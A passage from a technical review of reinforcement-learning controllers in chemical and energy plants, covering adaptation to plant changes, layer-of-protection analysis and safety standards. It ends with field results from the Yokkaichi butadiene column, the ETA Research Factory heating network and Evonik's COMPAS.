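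The matrix $\Lambda$ sets how quickly the probabilities react. Suppose two models start equally likely, their errors are 1 and 2, and $\Lambda$ is 0.5. The better model then has a probability of 82% after one step and 95% after two. A minimum probability keeps any model from being ruled out permanently, since the plant may return to an earlier regime. In the most robust version, each model has its own policy, and the controller applies the weighted average of their actions.

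The test used a simulated reactor that makes C from A and B. The policies set the feed ratio, the feed flow and the reactor's temperature setpoint. The bank contained four models, all with the wrong formula for the reaction rate, and the product grade changed on day 5 of 10. All the policies kept the outflow within its limits, but product density was harder:

- A policy trained on one model broke the density limit even before the grade change.
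- A single policy trained on the weighted average of the models' outputs kept within the limit for five days, then broke it severely.
- Separate policies with averaged actions coped much better with the change.

The single-model policy could earn more because it ran closer to the limits. Conventional optimisation and control also earned more, but they broke limits in the first five days when using one inaccurate model and during the grade change when using another. With a perfect model, they met the limits in about 98% of operating conditions. The comparison favours the model bank because each conventional controller had only one model. MPC can also use a model bank, as Yu and colleagues did in 1992 to regulate blood pressure.

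Rastegarpour and colleagues prove that the averaged action keeps the plant within its limits if each policy keeps its own model within those limits and the true plant is the same weighted average of the models. The proof also assumes that the inputs have the same effect in every model and in the plant. Fouling violates this assumption because it changes the coolant's effect. If the inputs act nonlinearly, the proof bounds the next state only from above, so it does not guarantee that the plant stays above its lower limits.

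The probabilities also add up to 1 even when no model fits. With errors of 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 2, the first model's probability would reach 99.6% after one step, although both models are badly wrong. An engineer therefore has to monitor the errors as well as the probabilities.

### Inferring the plant from recent measurements

Meta-learning trains a network on many plants so that it learns to adapt to a new one. The network is usually recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from step to step. It can therefore respond differently to the same error on different plants, which a policy that reads only the current error cannot do.

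In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained such a network to tune a PI loop. Each simulated training plant had a single lag and a delay, with a gain and time constant between 0.25 and 1. The critic received each plant's true parameters during training, but the finished network takes only the PI settings, the current error and the accumulated error as inputs.

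The network's internal state came to represent the plant's gain and time constant. These corresponded to two directions that accounted for 98% of the variation in the state. The starting state corresponded to a high gain, so the network began with small moves on an unfamiliar plant.

When the gain doubled from 0.5 to 1, the mean squared error during a setpoint change was 0.0032 with adaptation and 0.0290 with fixed settings. When the time constant drifted from 0.4 to 1, the error was 0.006 with adaptation and 0.0673 with fixed settings. The paper describes the second result as a 100-fold improvement, but the two errors differ by a factor of about 11.

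The network also tuned a simulated tank whose gain and time constant were far outside the training range. McClement and colleagues used a rough model to rescale the signals so that the tank looked like one of the training plants. The settings nearly converged in about four minutes. The rescaling still works when the estimated gain is off by a factor of two, but not when the gain changes sign, because every training plant had a positive gain.

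All the tests used single loops without limits on the controlled variable, and the study leaves a deeper analysis of stability to future work. Adaptation also depended on regular setpoint changes. The settings came within 10% of their final values after one change on the quickest plants and after 13 on the slowest. Even on the slowest plants, the settings were reasonable after the first change. For a slow plant with a time constant of one hour, 13 changes would take about six days.

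Elfeki, Zuliani and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC*, instead apply meta-learning to MPC's settings while updating its model. They tested this on a system that balances a ball on a plate. MPC can keep its explicit limits in this design, but it checks them using a model that is still changing.

### Probing a plant that has changed

Data from a plant held steady do not show how it would respond to a change in its inputs. Inputs are called persistently exciting when they vary enough, in enough directions, to determine every unknown parameter. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems With Parametric Uncertainties* (Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues, 2021) describes safe learning methods that depend on persistent excitation, and others that need less of it but rely on an exact model. After a change of regime, the engineer does not have an exact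 model.

Cross-coupling makes probing more dangerous. Suppose an engineer wants to measure the distillation column's gains with a standard error of 10%, using ten tests and an analyser with a random error of 0.01 percentage points. Each flow has to move by only about 0.0001 kmol/min in the strong direction, but by 0.016 kmol/min in the weak direction, which is 142 times as far.

If reflux moves 20% too far and boilup 20% too little, a test in the weak direction raises the light fraction by about 0.6 percentage points in the top product and 0.7 in the bottom. The test is meant to measure a response of only about 0.02 points. Impurity in the bottom product would rise from 1% to 1.7%, well off specification. Smaller moves are safer, but halving them requires four times as many tests, and the column has to settle after each one.

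A safety filter blocks large moves near a limit, where an accurate gain matters most, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between testing the process and staying within its limits. Running further from the limit leaves room for tests but usually costs money. Tests can also change the setpoints of working control loops, which then correct much of the unintended movement. This only works if those loops are still stable in the new regime.

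A policy can also learn to balance probing the process against performance, which is known as dual control. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues describe agents that Byun and colleagues developed to identify a batch's parameters while optimising it. The reward has to include a penalty for breaking a limit during a probe, or the agent will not account for that risk.

### Fine-tuning and transfer

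Fine-tuning continues a policy's training on the changed plant. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained on a simulated reactor of 7.08 m³ continued learning on one of 6.90 m³. It did better than a policy trained from scratch on the second reactor, but the volumes differ by only 2.5%. The study's comparison with earlier methods used only the original reactor, so it does not test adaptation.

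The study describes the fine-tuning as safe but does not report whether any limits were broken. The reward depends on the reactant's concentration, which the study says is difficult to measure in real time. The policy needs only two temperatures, so a plant could run it without a concentration analyser, but fine-tuning it would require an analyser or at least a good estimate of the concentration.

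Batch plants can spread fine-tuning over many batches. Bloor and colleagues describe a method by Petsagkourakis and colleagues that trains a recurrent policy extensively on an approximate model, then continues training it on the true process. The method outperformed nonlinear MPC because it handled uncertainty and model error better.

Fine-tuning can also make a policy forget what it learned in earlier conditions. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robots, some of which lost and regained legs. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the limits and retain earlier learning. Penalising changes to network weights that were important for earlier tasks or limits helped only partly.

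The test was easier than controlling a plant in some respects, because the agents had information about when conditions changed and the limits applied only on average. The robots that lost legs also had a million steps in each condition. At 25 seconds a step, a million steps take about 290 days, which is longer than a heating season. A heating network's policy could adapt all summer and then control the network worse in winter than it had the year before.

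Transfer learning starts from a policy for a similar plant. Wang, Xiao and Wu (2024), in *Safe Transfer-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems*, collect data and train only inside a control invariant set, and analyse how differences between the plants affect the error in the policy. They report shorter training and guaranteed safety on chemical processes. Of the adaptive methods here, this one protects limits best, but the set has to be invariant for the new plant. After fouling, for example, the old set for Bo and colleagues' reactor would include states from which overheating is unavoidable. A set that is invariant under both conditions would be safe, but computing it requires an estimate of how severe fouling can get, and it leaves the clean reactor less room to operate.

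### Detecting a change and handing over

If adaptation is too risky, a monitor can compare measurements with a model's predictions and switch to a conventional controller when they disagree. Rosenthal places the column's simulation check in this tradition of guarding a complex controller with a simple, trusted mechanism. The check also blocks a proposal if the simulation fails to finish, which is a sensible default when the plant may have moved outside the model's range.

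Detecting a change in the plant takes time. Suppose a model's temperature predictions normally have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 K, and the change adds a constant error of 1 K. An alarm triggered when the average of the last 20 errors exceeds 0.67 K would rarely sound by mistake, and would catch the change about 93% of the time once all 20 errors came from the changed plant. Collecting those 20 errors at 25 seconds a step takes over eight minutes. Bo and colleagues' reactor can pass its temperature limit in seven seconds from a bad state, so an alarm cannot replace a safety margin.

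Coupling can also make a change hard to detect. In normal operation, the column's weak direction contributes very little to the measurements, so its gain could halve without triggering an alarm. The change might become apparent only when an operator asks for purer products.

The conventional controller should start from the current valve positions, with its integral term set to match, so that the handover doesn't disturb the plant. It should also take over all strongly coupled loops together. If a PI loop took over only the column's top product, boilup would eventually have about 1/35 of its open-loop effect on the bottom product, and a policy still controlling boilup might never have trained on a plant that responds so weakly.

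### Re-identifying an MPC model

When a plant under MPC changes, engineers usually run new tests, refit the model and check its gains. These tests pose the same conflict between probing the plant and keeping it safe. But once engineers have a new model, MPC can use it at the next control step, whereas a learned policy would normally have to be retrained and tested again.

Several methods are meant to reduce the testing. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) proposes a non-invasive correction for an outdated MPC model. It simulates a pilot-scale distillation column with errors in gain and delay large enough to make MPC's performance unacceptable. *Adaptive Learning of Hybrid Models for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2020) updates the neural-network part of a column model from operating data, and gives less weight to data recorded away from steady state. This limits learning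 from misleading transients, but steady operation provides little information about the weak direction. *Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control Using Real-Time Transfer Learning* (Abdullah, Kadakia and Christofides, 2024) modifies an existing model instead of training a new one when new data are scarce.

Reinforcement learning can also update the controller's model. Bloor and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and Li in which a learning agent continually adjusts the model parameters of an economic MPC as the catalyst loses activity. A poor update can still cause a constraint violation, but the agent never sets a valve directly, and engineers can limit each parameter to physically plausible values.

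## Safeguards and results on real plants

Conventional controllers also fail, so plants have never relied on the control system alone to prevent accidents. They have other layers of protection, which stay in place when a learned policy takes over some of the valves. But the policy can change how often those layers have to act, and it can cause failures that used to happen separately to happen at the same time.

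### Where the policy sits

IEC 61511, the international safety standard for instrumented systems in process plants, separates ordinary control from protection. PID loops, MPC and learned policies belong to the control layer. Alarms and operator action form the next layer, followed by the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. The last device protecting the vessel is usually a relief valve, which opens mechanically, without software.

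Engineers describe each layer by its probability of failing when the plant needs it. A relief valve with a failure probability of 0.01 fails on average once in 100 demands, so it reduces the risk 100-fold. Safety instrumented functions have grades called safety integrity levels (SIL). The probability of failure is between 0.1 and 0.01 for SIL 1, and between 0.01 and 0.001 for SIL 2.

A layer-of-protection analysis checks whether the layers are sufficient. It multiplies the frequency of each cause by the probability that every layer fails to stop it, then adds up the causes:

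$$F = \sum_i f_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the number of times a year that cause $i$ occurs and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that layer $j$ fails to stop it. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through an example for a buffer vessel that can overfill with liquid hydrocarbon, burst and cause a fatal fire. The company wants this to happen at most once in a million years.

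| | Level control loop fails | Operator error during start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| High-level alarm fails to prevent it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pressure control loop fails to vent the vessel | 1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Someone is nearby | 0.1 | 1 |
| Deaths a year | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

Neither the alarm nor the pressure loop counts as independent protection against a failed level loop, because the alarm is part of that loop and the pressure loop runs in the same control system. Without further protection, someone would die about once every 8,300 years. The safety instrumented system therefore has to reduce the risk about 120-fold, which puts it in SIL 2.

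### Why a better policy earns no extra credit

This calculation treats the control layer as both a cause of accidents and a safeguard against them, and IEC 61511 limits what engineers may assume about it in each role. They assume that a control loop fails dangerously once in ten years when it is the cause, and that it reduces the risk by a factor of 10 at most when it is a safeguard. The consultancy Kenexis adds that the standard allows only two control-layer items in one accident scenario and requires them to be independent.

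Beedle considers one dangerous failure per control loop every ten years pessimistic. At that rate, a site with 200 loops would have one every two or three weeks, which does not match what most operators see. Many real faults are also gradual, such as a drifting instrument, and operators often correct them in time. But Beedle advises against assuming a lower rate, because the control system would then have to be designed and regularly tested as a safety system.

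A policy that never fails in simulation therefore gets the same figure as an ordinary PID loop. No proof is available to use instead, since *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* lists no intrinsic closed-loop guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains without a model of the plant's dynamics.

If a policy fails more than once in ten years, however, the analysis has to use the higher failure rate. The penalised policy on the PC-Gym reactor left its temperature band in about 0.03% of time steps, or roughly 380 steps a year at that plant's control interval. If the edge of the band were the trip point and violations came in groups of ten, the safety system would have to act about 38 times a year, whereas the usual calculation assumes at most one demand a year. Each trip would also stop production, so the owner would probably switch the policy off long before anyone was hurt.

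A safeguard is also harder to test when it is a learned policy. Beedle notes that if operators use the pressure loop to vent the vessel every six weeks, they will discover a stuck valve under harmless conditions. This routine use reveals much less about a neural network than about equipment faults, because operators can infer little from the network's response to normal venting pressures about how it would respond to a pressure it has never encountered.

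### When one policy drives several valves

Beedle also argues that denying all credit to the pressure loop is too strict. If the whole control system failed, the plant would probably shut down and the feed to the vessel would stop. A fault that disabled only the pressure and level loops is very unlikely if they use separate input and output cards. On this reasoning, the pressure loop reduces the risk from a level-loop failure by a factor of 10, and SIL 1 is enough.

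If a single policy reads the level and pressure and sets both valves, a failed level sensor, a software fault or an unfamiliar feed could make it overfill the vessel and keep the vent closed at the same time. Separate cards no longer help, because both valves depend on the same policy.

Start-up is also a problem. The operator fills the vessel by hand while the policy controls only the vent, a combination that may never have occurred in training. A cautious engineer would therefore give the vent no credit as a safeguard during start-up either.

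| Arrangement | Deaths a year without the safety system | Highest allowed failure probability of the safety system | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two loops, accepted as independent | 0.00003 | 0.033 | SIL 1 |
| Two loops, no credit after a control failure | 0.00012 | 0.0083 | SIL 2 |
| One policy, no credit for the vent | 0.0003 | 0.0033 | SIL 2 |

In this example, replacing two reasonably independent loops with one policy makes the safety system's task ten times harder, even though the policy fails no more often than a PID loop.

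Cross-coupling is a good reason to use a central controller, which can coordinate reflux and boilup on a distillation column. But if the analyser for the top product sticks, the false reading can affect both flows immediately. With separate loops, the top loop would move only the reflux, and boilup would change only when the bottom product did.

MPC has the same weakness, but if it stops, the PID loops below it can hold their last targets. A policy that sets valves directly needs an equivalent fallback.

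Duplicating the policy would not make it independent. Kenexis warns that a control system with a second computer on hot standby does not count as redundant. Two copies of a network will also produce the same error when they receive the same measurements. A safety filter that shares the policy's sensors, computer and valves may prevent many violations, but it is part of the control layer and is subject to the same limit.

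Operators are not fully independent either. In a presentation on the limits of layer-of-protection analysis, Britain's safety regulator, HSE (2016), noted that operators often perform both control and risk-reduction tasks. It also noted that the method suits complex systems poorly because dependent failures violate its assumptions. An operator responding to an alarm may rely on the same sensor that gave the controller a false reading.

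These dependencies matter most where instruments provide all the protection. Kenexis gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor in which an uncontrolled exothermic reaction could release hydrogen and flammable hydrocarbons. When instruments alone must reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires engineers to look again for a safer design or a non-instrumented safeguard, and to reconsider common causes of failure. If they must still rely on instruments, they have to quantify the risk of the control and safety systems failing together. That analysis would have to include any policy that controlled both the feed and the quench, which cools the reaction.

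### Standards for AI and functional safety

A learned controller outside the safety system does not need a new kind of safety standard, as long as conventional equipment can protect the plant whatever the controller does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on risks and methods, covers this arrangement and two others, AI inside a safety function and AI used to design one.

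Using a neural network inside the safety function is much harder to justify, and the rules for it are unfinished. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow the 2024 report. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part will give guidance that also covers conventional safety functions around AI systems. The third part, which will contain worked examples, was at the committee-draft stage when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

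The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, is also under revision. The draft scope published by BSI sorts software algorithms into technology classes. Class I is meant for algorithms that established safety methods can handle, and the standard applies to them without additional requirements. Class II algorithms must also meet the requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. A neural network policy would be unlikely to qualify for class I.

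According to IEC's summary, the draft of the first part clarifies how the scope treats artificial intelligence, human factors and security. The second part adds requirements on common-cause failures, and IEC lists voting on it as closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Until then, an engineer who wants to put a learned policy in a safety function has no finished international requirements to follow.

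### Official guidance on AI in plants

Cybersecurity agencies have been quicker to address AI in the control layer. The US agency CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies from seven countries. It gives voluntary guidance on integrating AI into the computers and devices that run physical equipment.

It advises owners to first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they do use AI, they should limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and provide a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. They should also set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system.

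The agencies name several of the problems that process engineers face with learned policies: changes to production can make a model less accurate, tighter coupling of actions raises the risk of cascading failure, and problems can escalate before operators notice. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Human approval is practical when a valve move is due every 15 minutes, because an operator has time to check it. Bo and colleagues' reactor can overheat within seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check each move. On such a plant, the thresholds and the return to conventional control have to be automatic.

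CISA warns that during long periods of successful automation, staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. In the buffer-vessel calculation, the operator's response to the alarm counts for a factor of 10. That figure may become too high if operators have not controlled the vessel by hand for several years.

Some of the security advice is easier to follow for advisory systems than for controllers. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system permanent access to the network. A policy that sets valves must send commands into the network, so the simplest way to follow the advice is to run the policy on a computer inside it. The agencies also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, which would let investigators distinguish its actions from those of operators and other controllers.

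### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The longest documented use of reinforcement learning on a chemical plant began in 2022 on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column belonged to the chemical company JSR during the first test and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The policy uses FKDPP, the multi-agent method that the control-equipment company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

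Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level in the column steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. Staff told Yokogawa that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant's existing control system and with advanced process control.

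According to Yokogawa (2022), the two companies prepared for the first test by building a simulator from the plant's design information and training the policy on it. They then compared the policy's choices with past operating data, including data from times when problems occurred. Next they ran the policy on live data, checked stability and product quality, and asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory.

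For six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have made about 17,500 decisions. The review was a simple way to find bad actions, but it could not show what the policy would have done after a rejected recommendation, because the plant never reached the state that recommendation would have led to.

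The policy then controlled the valves by itself for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over during that time, and the column made no off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not considered.

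Rule-based limits restricted the policy's actions throughout. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to normal control at any time. ENEOS's production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". In layer-of-protection analysis terms, the policy replaced manual operation in the control layer, and the other layers were unchanged.

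None of these accounts reports how often the rule-based limits changed or blocked an action. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the policy learned to stay within the limits or the rules kept it there. The staff say that the policy holds the level within 5% of its target and they would like to reduce this to about 2%.

The case shows that a learned policy can coordinate two valves on a real column. How strongly the valves were coupled is unclear, because the companies have not published the column's gains. There is also no comparison with a newly designed MPC. ENEOS deliberately chose a task that its existing controllers did not handle well. That was sensible, but it makes the result a poor guide to how the policy would compare with a good conventional controller.

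This also affects the project's best-known figure, the 40% reduction in steam use and related carbon dioxide emissions that Yokogawa (2023) reported relative to manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole column could be smaller.

### Seasons, maintenance and four years of use

After a maintenance shutdown, the policy went back into service for almost a year before ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. The outside temperature varied by about 40 °C during that time, and the feed composition changed daily. Yokogawa reports stable levels and good product quality throughout. This is better evidence about changes of season than any simulation in the literature, because the column was responding to real changes in weather and feed.

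The evidence on changes to the equipment is less clear. Yokogawa said in its 2023 release that the same control model could remain in use after modifications during a routine shutdown. In a later account, it described a new version, "with even higher stability", that started in April 2022 after the plant's maintenance shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old version still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway, or if they refer to different shutdowns. But they don't establish whether one unmodified policy ran through both the winter test and the following year. None of the accounts describes a large change in throughput.

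By 2026, the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Control Global. Although that is long for an industrial trial, it is too short to prove safety. If dangerous failures occur at random, four years without one shows, with 99% confidence, only that they happen fewer than about 1.2 times a year. Supporting the usual assumption of one dangerous failure in ten years with the same confidence would take 46 years without a failure. The plant does not need this proof because its other layers allow for a control failure, but a company that wanted to remove one of those layers would need it.

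Nearly all of this information comes from the companies involved. Yokogawa sells the technology and sponsored the Control Global article. The Japanese government subsidised the first project. The companies have strong reasons not to exaggerate the safety of a running plant, but they also choose which results to publish. An independent study with the steam data, level records and number of interventions would make the case much more useful to other plants.

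### The ETA Research Factory heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) provides a more complete comparison, with a less favourable result. It analyses a policy that ran the high-temperature heating network of the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. Two combined heat and power units and a gas boiler supply the heat. One storage tank can charge or discharge on command, and a second, passive tank acts as a buffer between supply and demand.

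Every three minutes, the policy chooses one of three settings for each of the four controllable devices, which gives 81 combinations. Local controllers still handle the pumps, valves and temperatures. A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, so that each combined heat and power unit runs for at least three hours once it starts.

The buffer's middle temperature must stay between 45 and 85 °C when the factory is producing. If it leaves this range, a programmable controller on site restores the old rule-based control until the temperature is back within the range. Unlike a safety filter, this fallback acts only after a violation. It then restores the same policy, which could cause another violation, so a plant where crossing the limit is more dangerous would need a wider margin and a person to approve switching back to the policy.

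The policy trained in a detailed simulator that its developers had calibrated with plant data. In a two-day check, the simulated totals were within 6% of the measured totals for electricity and 5% for gas. The table compares 90 simulated days with three days on the real network for each controller.

| | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
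| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of the heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward per day | −20 | −15 | −32 | −99 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18%, but on the real network it cost 4% more than the rules and supplied heat at a lower temperature. Its only advantage there was slightly lower carbon dioxide emissions.

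The simulator correctly predicted the rule-based controller's temperature shortfall of 1.1 K, but underestimated the policy's shortfall by a factor of almost four. One likely reason is that the policy used the equipment differently, keeping the active storage on all the time, switching it often between charging and discharging, and never using the second heat and power unit. Errors in the storage model would hardly affect a controller that uses the storage less, and matching energy totals over two days would not reveal them. A simulator validated against an existing controller may therefore be inaccurate for a policy that behaves differently.

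Some of the difference may come from the test itself, because three days is short and the two controllers started from different storage temperatures. But the factory controlled the heat demand, and a shortfall three times as large is hard to attribute to the starting state alone.

The network remained stable, but the policy failed to deliver the required service, which was a bigger problem than the safety limits. In production mode the target is 70 °C, so even a 3.5 K shortfall leaves the water more than 20 K above the lower limit, although the limit applies to the middle of the buffer tank and the target to the top. Lademann and colleagues do not report how often the fallback took over, and their figures include any time it was in control.

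The devices are coupled because they all heat the same water, and the policy responded by leaving one of them off. Constantly cycling the storage made the network behave as if it held more water, which steadied the temperature but did not exploit changes in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. With a step every three minutes, a reward one day ahead is 480 steps away, so the discount factor must be about 0.9986 to give it half the weight of an immediate reward.

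The test covered different production modes, but the researchers chose a network that the weather hardly affects so that experiments would be repeatable. The test therefore cannot show how a policy would handle the first cold week of autumn in a district heating system. The researchers expect gradual wear, new components and new pricing to require repeated simulator changes and retraining, often with a new search for suitable training settings.

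### Other field tests

Lademann and colleagues found very few other tests on real industrial energy systems. Ranzau had already deployed reinforcement learning at the same factory and developed ways to improve the transfer from simulation. Du and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to heating and cooling in buildings, and Yi and colleagues applied it to energy storage in a scale-model factory. Lademann and colleagues consider both applications less complex than an industrial energy system.

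For eight days, Gil and colleagues (2025) controlled the acidity of an open photobioreactor, an outdoor tank in which microalgae grow. Their policy first learned from the behaviour of a PID controller, then continued to learn each day as conditions changed. The trial is one of the few field tests of adaptation, but eight days is too short to include a change of season. It also provides no evidence about cross-coupling, because acidity was the only controlled variable. The industrial dividing-wall column is closer to a typical coupled plant, but it is weak evidence about safety because there are no figures on limit violations.

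COMPAS, an AI system that Evonik described in November 2026, appears to combine a fast process model with an optimiser rather than use a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Evonik's subsidiary Oxeno uses it at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The system uses current plant data to recommend efficient operating points on a dashboard, and an operator decides whether to follow them. Evonik mentions no reward or trial-and-error training, which would indicate reinforcement learning.

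One of its applications is the separation of 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, a task much like the one at Yokkaichi. Plants often run such columns with a wide safety margin on purity, which uses extra energy. Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications and hopes for savings of 9% to 18% in the long term. The 6% is not directly comparable with the 40% from Yokkaichi because the baselines differ, but it shows that a plant can save some of this extra energy while an operator still makes every decision.
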